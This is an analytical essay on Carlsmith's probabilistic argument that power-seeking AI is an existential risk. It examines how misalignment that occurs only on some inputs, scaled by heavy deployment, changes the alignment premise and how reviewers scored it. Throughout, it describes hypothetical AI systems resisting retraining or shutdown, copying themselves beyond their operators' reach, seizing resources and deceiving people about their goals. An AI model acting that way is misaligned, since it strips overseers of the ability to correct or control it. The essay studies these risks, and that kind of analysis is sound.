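# Input-dependent misalignment in quantitative estimates of AI power-seeking risk

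## What is the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and how does it define misalignment?

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that humans build AI systems that seek power over them, and permanently lose control of those systems. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others made versions of the argument that this could happen before Joseph Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. He takes the term "existential catastrophe" from Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would include extinction, and could include a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens.

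Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because an AI system trying to keep its power would resist people's attempts to take that power away, and might outsmart them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. A harmful system that doesn't seek power is limited to the power it already has, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and stop it.

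### APS systems and the six premises

The argument concerns systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This requires less than "human-level AI", since a system could excel in a few domains and be poor at everything else. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and uses it to plan moves, does this, unlike a thermostat. Strategic awareness means that the system's models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo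 lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

Carlsmith also says he does not assume that an APS system plans in every circumstance, or that its objectives stay constant from one circumstance to another. So the definition allows for a system that pursues different objectives on different inputs.

The table lists his premises, which are all about what happens by 2070. Each credence is conditional on the premises above it, so the running product in the last column is the probability that all the premises down to that row are true.

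| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that seek no unintended power on any input they would meet in deployment than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
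| 4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

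In premise 3, which concerns alignment, Carlsmith gives 40 per cent credence to the claim that well-behaved systems will be much harder to build than badly behaved ones that still tempt people to use them. This is a comparison of difficulty, not the probability that advanced AI will be misaligned. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. He is much less sure that it will be very difficult to build one that only has to behave well under the conditions it actually meets. He thinks training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release.

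He bases the next two estimates mostly on how people would respond. By premise 4, the argument already assumes a world with strong incentives and tempting, misaligned systems, which raises his estimate. He keeps it at 65 per cent because he expects "warning shots" (misbehaviour by weaker systems, which people catch and correct), because the systems may have limited abilities or short time horizons, and because companies and governments try hard to avoid trillion-dollar failures. He gives premise 5 only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from everyone losing control of the future.

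Carlsmith calls his numbers, including the 5 per cent, unstable and subjective. When he puts low-end and high-end values into the premises, the product ranges from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent, depending, he says, partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall figure had risen above 10 per cent. He also treats the product as a lower bound, since an AI catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for this.

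He also worries about the method. People may fail to imagine properly what the world would look like if the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the final estimate regardless of the facts. As a check, he compresses the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gets about 5 per cent. This is only slightly reassuring, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

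### Misaligned behaviour, and a grid that fails in storms

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers don't intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. He leaves "intend" somewhat vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a shutdown carried out through the proper channels are generally unintended.

The last part of the definition separates misalignment from incompetence. Suppose designers want a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expected a share to rise. The designers didn't intend this behaviour, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as misaligned, because the system was pursuing the right objective and made a mistake. He compares an incompetent system to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and a misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company.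 Misaligned behaviour typically looks like competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

He admits that he has no rigorous way to decide whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. If necessary, he would consider dropping the word "alignment" and talking only about unintended behaviour. The unclear boundary is less of a problem for arguing about whether misaligned systems are possible than for counting how often a system misbehaves, which requires a rule for what to count.

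Carlsmith's main example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but because of a problem with its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storms. This behaviour may be quite harmful to the people of town B, and it is misaligned by the definition above. It appears only on certain inputs, so an engineer who watched the system through a month of calm weather would not see it.

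The grid system also never tries to gain power. It would be doing so if, for example, it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted operators who wanted to take away its control of the grid. Carlsmith reserves the term *misaligned power-seeking* for active efforts to gain or maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, acquiring money or computing resources without permission, misleading people about its goals and resisting retraining. Some cases are fairly harmless. A police robot that pins down the wrong person, but otherwise does as people tell it, has taken power it shouldn't have without threatening civilisation.

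Carlsmith connects misalignment to catastrophe through a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. If an APS system is misaligned on some inputs, and the misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning towards a problematic objective, he expects that by default it will also seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs. He expects this because power helps with almost any objective, and a strategically aware planner can see that it does. A common objection is that most humans plan strategically without being especially hungry for power. Carlsmith answers that this is largely due to their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few find it worth devoting their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

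He treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce a strategically aware grid controller that favours town A but never considers plans that involve taking power, although he suspects that keeping such a planner from noticing useful plans would be a "delicate dance". Even if the hypothesis is true, it only gives a reason to expect that a misaligned planner would seek power on *some* possible inputs. It does not establish how many such inputs there are, or whether the system will ever receive one.

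### Full and practical PS-alignment

That gap is the reason for having two standards of alignment. By an "input" Carlsmith means information that a system receives through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Reaching in and changing the system's internal parameters doesn't count, just as a soldier's loyalty needn't survive arbitrary brain surgery. With "PS" standing for power-seeking, the definitions run as follows:

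- A system is *fully PS-aligned* if it shows no misaligned power-seeking in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe.
- A system is *practically PS-aligned* if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will in fact receive.

The range of physically possible inputs, *P*, is enormous. It includes a nuclear bomb, a large asteroid and a bolt of lightning all striking the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. The inputs that the system will in fact receive, *D*, are a subset of *P*. Full PS-alignment requires good behaviour on every input in *P*, and practical PS-alignment requires it on every input in *D*. A fully PS-aligned system is therefore always practically PS-aligned, but the reverse doesn't hold. Because each definition covers every input in its range, a single input in *D* on which the system seeks power in a misaligned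 way is enough to make it practically PS-misaligned, however many inputs *D* contains.

Carlsmith adds in a footnote that practical alignment, the broader notion that covers all misaligned behaviour, holds *relative* to a set of inputs. The same is true of the power-seeking version. The grid controller is practically aligned in a region that never has the kind of storm that triggers its misaligned behaviour, but identical software on a stormier coast is not. Practical alignment therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings, including future inputs, and nobody has a complete list of those at deployment.

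Carlsmith says that practical alignment is what people ultimately care about, and premise 3 uses that standard. He still thinks full alignment would be very good to have, because designers would not have to predict or control what their systems encounter. He also thinks that if a system would seize power from its builders in some physically possible situation, that is at least a red flag about the project.

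### The designers' two-part task

Without full PS-alignment, designers have two things to get right. Carlsmith puts it in terms of a set of inputs *X*:

1. The designers need to make sure that the objectives the system pursues on *X* don't give rise to misaligned power-seeking.
2. They, along with other decision-makers, need to restrict the inputs the system receives to *X*.

If both parts succeed, *D* lies inside *X* and the system is practically PS-aligned. The larger the designers can make *X*, the less they need to restrict inputs, and if *X* covers all of *P*, they don't need to restrict inputs at all.

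An example he uses for a different purpose shows how the parts trade off. Suppose a system is trained to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows. It will then perform perfectly until it enters a maze with the arrow somewhere else. The example doesn't involve seeking power, but the structure is the same. Designers could add mazes with misplaced arrows to the training, which would enlarge *X*, or they could ensure that the system only ever enters mazes with the arrow at the exit.

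Besides shaping a system's objectives, designers can limit its capabilities and control its circumstances. A system that is good at one branch of science and bad at hacking has fewer ways to take power, and its behaviour is easier to predict and correct. A business controls circumstances when it hires a contractor who is motivated by money, pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account. But these controls have to keep pace with the system's abilities, since a contractor who is good enough at hacking could get into the account himself.

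It is hard to restrict a system to the kinds of input it met in training, because the world changes, partly through the system's own actions. Deployment also brings real influence, and a sophisticated system might recognise this difference from training and even wait for it. The more useful a system is, the more widely people will want to use it. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, whom scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment for solving problems. Once the chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections, people everywhere will want their help. The more uses people find for them, the more likely the chimpanzees are to encounter a situation in which seizing power would benefit them. Some people will knowingly deploy a misaligned system, and one reason Carlsmith lists for doing so is a belief that it will seek power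 "only on rare inputs".

### "Collectively" and "in aggregate"

Premise 4 requires deployed systems to *collectively* cause a trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5 requires their power-seeking, *in aggregate*, to disempower humanity. Neither premise requires any one system to do that much damage or to take over the world.

Carlsmith argues that a single decision to deploy an AI system may add very little risk, because that system probably won't misbehave, or couldn't do much harm if it did. But small risks accumulate over time and across many developers, and misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which humans have disempowered even though no single human rules the world.

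The argument applies a yes-or-no test to each system in premise 3, but premises 4 and 5 concern totals, to which some systems may contribute far more than others. If a system seeks power on some inputs and behaves well on the rest, is a yes-or-no verdict on its alignment enough to estimate existential risk? Or should the estimate be based on how often such systems misbehave, how widely people deploy them and how much is at stake where they do?

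## What happens to the alignment premise when a system is misaligned on only some inputs?

Carlsmith's standard in premise 3 is that systems would seek no unintended power "on any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". A system that tries to grab power on just one of a billion inputs fails this standard equally with one that tries on all of them.

Carlsmith isn't very worried about systems that misbehave constantly, which nobody would knowingly use. He worries more about systems that behave well often enough to be useful. Those are the systems most likely to show input-dependent misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour on some inputs but not others. So the test doesn't distinguish among the systems that matter most to his argument.

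### One failure is enough

Let *p*, the system's *rate*, be the probability that it attempts misaligned power-seeking on one input drawn from its ordinary use. Let *n*, its *exposure*, be the number of such inputs that its deployed copies together receive over some period. If the system always responds the same way to a given input, *p* is the share of inputs that trigger an attempt.

The chance that the system behaves well on one input is 1 − *p*. The chance that it behaves well on all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming that failures are independent, which shared triggers would upset. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

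1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a very small *p* this is almost exactly 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the result depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. The table uses an invented rate of 10⁻⁸, or one failure per hundred million inputs.

| Inputs received | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
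| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |

In the third row, whether the system counts as practically PS-aligned depends heavily on luck. If a hundred companies each deployed it and sent it a hundred million inputs, about 63 of the deployments would contain a failure. The same software would be practically PS-aligned in the other 37 or so.

### The same weights in a pilot and at scale

Suppose a company tests the system with 1,000 people, who each send it 100 inputs a day for ten days. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of these million inputs is what Carlsmith calls a "bad input", one on which the system seeks power in misaligned ways. The company then releases the system to a million people, who use it at the same rate. After ten days it has received a billion inputs and has almost certainly sought power at least once. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its responses,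 have not changed.

The grid controller on the stormy coast failed because it received a different kind of input, whereas this model just receives more inputs of the same kind. Whether it is practically PS-aligned depends on how many it receives, a bit like how a driver's chance of ever having an accident depends on how far she drives.

The answer also depends on what counts as one system. Suppose the billion inputs go to 1,000 copies of the model, a million each. If all the copies together are one system, it almost certainly fails the test. If each copy is a separate system, each has a 99 per cent chance of passing, and we should expect about 990 aligned systems and ten misaligned ones, all running the same weights. The definition applies to "a system" but doesn't specify whether that means one copy or all of them. The choice makes little difference to premises 4 and 5, which concern totals,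 but it could reverse someone's answer to premise 3.

The more inputs a system receives, the lower its failure rate has to be. A system has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a billion inputs without a failure only if its failure rate is below about one in 20 billion. For ten billion inputs, the limit is about one in 200 billion. No rate above zero is low enough if the number of inputs keeps growing. Heavy use therefore narrows the gap between practical and full PS-alignment. Designers have to account for anything that billions of ordinary inputs might contain, though still not for every physically possible input.

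A rate can be exactly zero, though, and then exposure doesn't matter. Carlsmith imagines systems that shut down in a controlled way, or ask people for guidance, when they receive an input their designers didn't intend. A grid controller built like this, with a narrow job and few kinds of input, might run for decades without seeking power once. A zero rate seems less likely for a general assistant that millions of people use for whatever they like. It would also be hard to confirm by testing. The forum post *Is alignment even falsifiable?* points out that a thousand clean results out of a thousand don't prove a system is aligned, although one bad example would prove it isn't. The system in the table would pass a thousand such tests 99.999 per cent of the time.

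### From 5 per cent to 12

Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build well-behaved systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that are still tempting to deploy. Rare failures make a well-behaved system harder to build, because designers have to eliminate practically every failure if the system will handle a very large number of inputs. They also make a misaligned system more tempting to deploy, because if it fails on only one input in 100 million, a company that tests it on a million random inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

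Carlsmith gives the premise only 40 per cent largely because he hopes that training and testing will deal with many of the problems. Both would reduce the share of inputs on which a system is misaligned, but neither would necessarily bring it to zero, which the premise's wording requires of an aligned system. Someone equally optimistic about training and testing could still give the premise 95 per cent by applying that wording literally to systems that receive billions of inputs.

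The 95 per cent figure is illustrative, not Carlsmith's own. If it replaces his 40 per cent and nothing else changes, the estimate rises from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12), without any new evidence about AI. To keep the estimate at about 5 per cent, the joint probability of premises 4 and 5 would have to fall from 26 per cent (0.65 × 0.40) to about 11 per cent.

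The chain is valid on the literal reading, because multiplying conditional probabilities works however weak premise 3 is, as long as the later credences are conditional on that same premise. The mistake would be to count a system that fails once in a hundred million inputs as satisfying premise 3, and then estimate premises 4 and 5 while imagining consistently hostile systems.

It is easy to misread Carlsmith's premise 3 as being about systems that are misaligned on all inputs. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets his premises beside the review's own claims. It pairs premise 3 with the claim that some capable systems will "develop goals which are misaligned with human goals", and doesn't mention inputs. This isn't a misquotation, since the review explains that its claims are closely related to his premises but not identical to them. But people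 tend to imagine a goal as something a system has all the time, and a reader who combines this picture with a 95 per cent credence in the literal premise 3 will overestimate the risk.

Probability theory shows how large the mistake is. Taking premises 1 and 2 as given throughout, the probability of premise 4 given premise 3 can't be more than the probability of premise 4 divided by the probability of premise 3. If premise 3 has a probability of 40 per cent, assuming it can multiply the probability of premise 4 by as much as 2.5. If premise 3 has a probability of 95 per cent, the most it can multiply it by is 1.05. Carlsmith's 65 per cent for premise 4 relies on a large increase, since he writes that the probability "goes up a lot" once he assumes the earlier premises. On the literal reading, premise 3 was already almost certain, so assuming it can't raise the probability of premise 4 by much.

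He warns that people update too little on the earlier premises of a long argument. Here they would be updating too much.

### Which premise should absorb the difference?

Suppose the 95 per cent is made up of two sorts of world. In 40 points of it, misaligned power-seeking is common or serious enough for Carlsmith's later credences to be right. In the other 55 points, the deployed systems seek power only on rare inputs. Let *r* be the probability that premises 4 and 5 both hold in these rare-failure worlds. The estimate for the whole argument is then

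0.52 × (0.40 × 0.26 + 0.55 × *r*) × 0.95,

where 0.52 is the probability of premises 1 and 2, and 0.95 is the credence in premise 6.

This gives the original 5.1 per cent if *r* is zero, 6.5 per cent if *r* is 5 per cent, and 7.9 per cent if *r* is 10 per cent. It reaches 12.2 per cent only if *r* is 26 per cent, the same as in the worlds where misalignment is common. Leaving the total at 5 per cent therefore means assuming that rare failures never end in disaster, while accepting 12 means assuming that they are just as dangerous as common ones. Both assumptions look wrong. An *r* of 5 per cent adds 1.4 points, which is similar to the point or two Carlsmith already adds for catastrophes that don't fit his premises.

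It also matters which of the later credences falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rare-failure worlds have a 5 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage and, given that damage, a 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. The credence in premise 4 then falls to (0.40 × 0.65 + 0.55 × 0.05) / 0.95, or about 30 per cent. The credence in premise 5 falls only from 40 to about 37 per cent, because if AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, we are probably not in a rare-failure world, and Carlsmith's original reasoning about premise 5 mostly applies.

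| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's credences | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Literal premise 3, later credences carried over | 95% | 65% | 40% | 12.2% |
| Literal premise 3, later credences re-estimated | 95% | 30% | 37% | 5.3% |

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this kind of adjustment to premise 6 when he reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives and would probably win. Most of the AIs that did take over would therefore be "only subtly misaligned", and their rule might not be so bad. He gave the example of an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but doesn't care enough about opera. He thought 95 per cent was much too high for premise 6.

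Carlsmith disagreed, replying that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people wanted to stop what was happening and couldn't. He also doubted that a world run by a GDP maximiser would turn out well, since maximising one measure tends to break its connection with human welfare.

By "subtly", Aschenbrenner means that an AI's objectives are only slightly wrong, not that it rarely acts on bad ones. His GDP maximiser might maximise GDP on every input. But both men accept that the credence in a later premise should depend on what sort of misaligned system would remain if the earlier premises held, though they disagree about which sort that would be.

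### Do premises 4 and 5 solve the problem?

A defender of the argument can say that none of this is an objection. Carlsmith never claims that every practically PS-misaligned system is dangerous. The "robo-cop" in his footnote, a police robot that pins down the wrong person, counts as seeking power in a misaligned way. If a police force ran ten thousand of these robots for twenty years, one such incident would make the fleet practically PS-misaligned. Carlsmith recognizes that the category is broad and says he won't try to narrow it.

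Premise 3 can be left broad because the later premises narrow the range of cases. If a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down. If a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, it might be very hard to remove. Under premise 3, each counts as one failure, but only the system that copied itself looks likely to contribute much to a trillion dollars of damage. On this defence, premise 3 is meant to establish that people will be tempted to deploy systems that aren't entirely safe, and premises 4 and 5 cover how much harm those systems do.

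"Any" is also the right word in some cases. Carlsmith compares powerful misaligned systems to an engineered virus that has a significant chance of killing almost everyone if it escapes. He thinks the building that stores this virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, though a bridge doesn't have to. When one failure could kill almost everyone, the chance of at least one failure is close to the number we want to estimate, and containing the virus on 99.99 per cent of days is little reassurance.

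This defence shows that the argument is valid and that Carlsmith didn't overlook harmless failures. The point that premise 3 compares difficulties and doesn't count failures is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of building a well-behaved system depends on how few failures the system is allowed, and therefore on its exposure.

The defence also leaves nearly all of the estimating to premise 4. To estimate the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, a forecaster needs some idea of how often systems will seek power, in what situations, and how much harm each attempt could do. Premise 3 reduces all of that to a yes or a no. If the answer is yes in 95 per cent of cases, the forecaster learns almost nothing from it. The difficulty moves to premise 4, where it is easier to overlook because that premise appears to start from a substantial finding about alignment.

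Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that misaligned planners will tend to seek power. Carlsmith describes its prediction one circumstance at a time, so it doesn't fill this gap. If a system would plan towards a bad objective in some circumstance C, seeking power in C would help, and the system's models are good enough to recognise this, then we should expect it to seek power in C. For a strategically aware grid controller that favours town A only during storms, the hypothesis predicts power-seeking during storms but makes no prediction about calm weather.

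Getting from there to the disempowerment of humanity takes a stronger claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the argument from power-seeking rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence that none of the leading defences establishes. If he is right, a literal premise 3 gives little support to premise 5, and *r* should be low. It still shouldn't be zero, because one storm might be enough if a capable system used it to copy itself somewhere its operators couldn't reach.

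Carlsmith's later essays focus on a narrower range of inputs. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he focuses on "dangerous inputs", which he defines as contexts where successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* the challenge is getting good motivations to carry over to "practically-relevant" inputs unlike those in training. The robo-cop would pass a test that covered only dangerous inputs, because pinning down the wrong person gives it no real prospect of going rogue.

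Two systems with the same overall failure rate could also get opposite results on such a test. Suppose one input in a million is dangerous, so a billion inputs include a thousand dangerous ones. If a system's failures are spread evenly over all its inputs at a rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance that it fails on any of the thousand is about 0.001 per cent. If another system fails on 1 per cent of dangerous inputs and on no others, its overall rate is also 10⁻⁸, but the chance that it fails on at least one of the thousand is over 99.99 per cent.

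## How have people who put numbers on the argument read the alignment premise?

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to score Carlsmith's premises, and twelve let him publish their answers. Their credences in premise 3 range from 0.1 per cent to 95 per cent. Much of this spread must be real disagreement about how hard alignment will be, but some reviewers may also have been answering different questions, because the premise exists in several wordings, not all of which mention inputs.

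### Aligned on which inputs?

The questionnaire Aschenbrenner completed states premise 3 in terms of practical PS-alignment and mentions inputs only in a footnote defining the term. The reviewers were supposed to read the full report first, so they could have learned the definition there.

In the report's abstract, Carlsmith writes that "aligned" systems will be much harder to build than "misaligned" ones, and that some of the misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. To someone who reads only the abstract, this makes misalignment sound like something a system either has or lacks, and premise 4 sound like the moment when the system acts on it.

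Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses almost the same words as the abstract. He took them from a version of the argument that Carlsmith was about to publish, so Carlsmith, not Thorstad, left out the inputs. Thorstad did change the premises into unconditional claims. That suits his purpose, which is to find out whether anyone has given good reasons to believe them. But if you assigned probabilities to his premises, you couldn't simply multiply them.

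Thorstad is more interested in how far an agent would go for power than in how often it would try. Using himself as an example, he says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he may bend these scruples "from time to time". An AI system with this character might well be practically PS-misaligned, since bending its scruples once to gain power would be enough, but Thorstad wouldn't regard it as a threat to humanity. He thinks the argument needs agents that seek so much power that they would permanently disempower everyone if they succeeded.

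As a reviewer, Thorstad gave premise 3 a credence of 0.1 per cent. That figure is hard to defend if occasionally bending a rule is enough for a system to fail the test, and much easier to defend if only the ruthless pursuit of power counts. He may also just think power-seeking will be easy to avoid altogether.

One reader, who summarised the report and then rescored its premises, instead widened the range of inputs. The summary defines a PS-aligned system as one that is aligned on all physically possible inputs, which is Carlsmith's *full* PS-alignment, and gives the premise 55 per cent. That figure is still about difficulty, as in the original, because the reader assigns the other 45 per cent to the possibility that the problem is "not too difficult". It is not the chance that systems will be misaligned on some physically possible input. The problem is also Carlsmith's two-part task for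 designers, which aims at *practical* alignment.

The wider definition matters more for premise 4, which the same reader puts at 85 per cent because there could be a huge number of dangerous inputs and a misaligned system would probably meet at least one. This reasoning makes sense if "misaligned" means misaligned on some possible input, because the system might never receive that input. But under Carlsmith's definition, a practically PS-misaligned system always meets a bad input. Premise 4 must then be about whether the resulting power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage, and meeting one bad input is a weak reason to expect that. The reader's total of 14 per cent depends on this 85 per cent.

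### The credences

Besides Aschenbrenner and Thorstad, the named reviewers were the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares. The forecasting company Good Judgment later gave a very similar questionnaire to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The table gives the median of their final answers, from May 2023. The last column is the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which some reviewers didn't calculate from the premises.

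| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Soares | 95%, given only premise 1 | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | – | over 77% |
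| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | no answer | over 80% | well below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Superforecasters | 58% | 25% | 5% | 1% |

People who read premise 3 literally, so that one failure in a billion inputs counts as misalignment, should tend to give it a high credence and premise 4 a low one. The first anonymous reviewer fits this pattern, with 80 per cent on premise 3 and 10 per cent on premise 4. The superforecasters fit it too. They were more confident than Carlsmith in premise 3, but their medians for premises 3, 4 and 5 multiply to about 0.7 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for his credences.

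The reviewers' credences are weak evidence about how anyone read the premise. The anonymous reviewer's low figure for premise 4 seems to come from optimism that people would notice early failures and correct them, rather than from a belief that failures would be rare. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high credences to both premises, as you'd expect from people who are pessimistic in general. Wallace gave 30 per cent for premise 3 and 95 per cent for premise 4, the reverse of the pattern expected from a literal reader. He suspects that anyone who understands how to build APS systems will also understand a lot about their goals. Among the ten reviewers who scored both premises separately, the correlation between the two credences is only about 0.2, and ten people are too few to conclude much from it.

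Different readings of a definition can change a forecast. One superforecaster gave two answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for his spreadsheet.

### Mild, subtle and occasional misalignment

Carlsmith also summarised each reviewer's main objections. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots, and Tarsney was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding very damaging failures. None of the summarised objections concerns systems that misbehave only on some inputs.

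Garfinkel comes close to raising the issue in his full review. He gives premise 3 15 per cent, but notes that he is "a little unsure what counts as PS-misaligned". Some cases might be fairly mild or benign, so he assumes a minimum level of seriousness. His 15 per cent therefore applies to a narrower claim than the one in the questionnaire. His credence in the literal claim should be at least as high, and could be far higher, but he doesn't give a figure for it.

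Garfinkel also describes a system that is misaligned only on some inputs. In his example, designers use human feedback to train an AI system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, and the system learns to avoid that door but not fire exits in general. In a new building it remains non-violent but sometimes walks through the fire exits. He sees no reason to expect this system to seek power on any input.

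Carlsmith found the fire-exit example useful, and conceded that giving too little weight to a rule about fire exits doesn't look like the sort of objective that creates a reason to seek power. Garfinkel would prefer to skip asking whether a system is misaligned in some way, and ask directly how likely it is to seek power in misaligned ways. Carlsmith thought this might well be better.

Garfinkel argues more broadly that some failures are much further from what training rewarded than others. A system that has learned to avoid exit signs in green paint might easily ignore one in red. But if people consistently penalise coercion and violence, it would take an "extremely large generalization failure" for the system to try to conquer the world. If he's right, most of the inputs on which a system fails would lead to failures closer to what training rewarded, like ignoring the red sign. Carlsmith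 replied that he worries more about training that rewards good behaviour done for bad motives, such as behaving well now to get power later. In that case, a system could do well in training without having learned to avoid violence in the way Garfinkel has in mind.

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise 3 but expected very different systems from those Carlsmith expects. He assigned the vast majority of the 40 per cent to "subtly misaligned" systems and very little to systems that carry out a "crazy 20 year deception scheme". Carlsmith doesn't accept that these are the two main kinds of misalignment to consider. Aschenbrenner also found the division into steps less useful from premise 3 onwards. His 20 per cent for premise 5 mostly leaves out takeovers by subtly misaligned systems. He writes that if he had counted them, he would have lowered his credence in premise 6, which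 was already down to 50 per cent.

Their exchange also shows how the phrase "on some inputs" can affect an argument. Aschenbrenner thinks it will be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, for example by defending against its hacking. Carlsmith answers that a misaligned defender will, by hypothesis, try to grab power on some inputs, so its users would have to control its opportunities and incentives. This reply is strong if the defender turns on its users in one battle out of ten, but weaker if it does so on one input in a billion, since it would then be dependable nearly all the time unless an opponent found that input and sent it on purpose.

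### Does multiplying the premises bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting the small number that results. Carlsmith already worried that his own method might make this mistake, and Soares (2021) was one of the reviewers who pressed him on it, in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*.

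Soares used three steps, giving 85 per cent to the arrival of APS systems by 2070, 95 per cent to something like premise 3, and 95 per cent to existential catastrophe from deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems if both of those hold. The product is about 77 per cent. He also thinks people have the structure backwards, because it is survival that requires many things to go right. Lifland has a similar complaint about the framing, though his six credences multiply to exactly the 30 per cent he gives overall. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 per cent, well below his overall 65 per cent.

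The superforecasters also answered a question about whether multiplying gave them a different result from estimating the risk directly. Their median overall probability was 1 per cent, but the medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2 per cent. Taking medians can produce a gap like this even when no forecaster has made a mistake, so the gap isn't necessarily evidence of the fallacy. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 20 and 90 per cent, 90 and 20 per cent, and 20 and 20 per cent. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and multiplying the medians gives 4 per cent. But the forecasters' own products are 18, 18 and 4 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

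Forgetting to take premise 3 into account when scoring premise 4 is a serious error if premise 3 describes a world that has gone badly wrong, but a minor one if premise 3 is read literally and is close to a truism. Suppose a forecaster who accepts premises 1 and 2 sees a 30 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, all of it in worlds where premise 3 is true, and forgets to raise that figure when scoring premise 4. With premise 3 at 40 per cent, the two premises multiply to 12 per cent, less than half of what the forecaster believes. With a literal premise 3 at 95 per cent, they multiply to 28.5 per cent, only 1.5 points too low.

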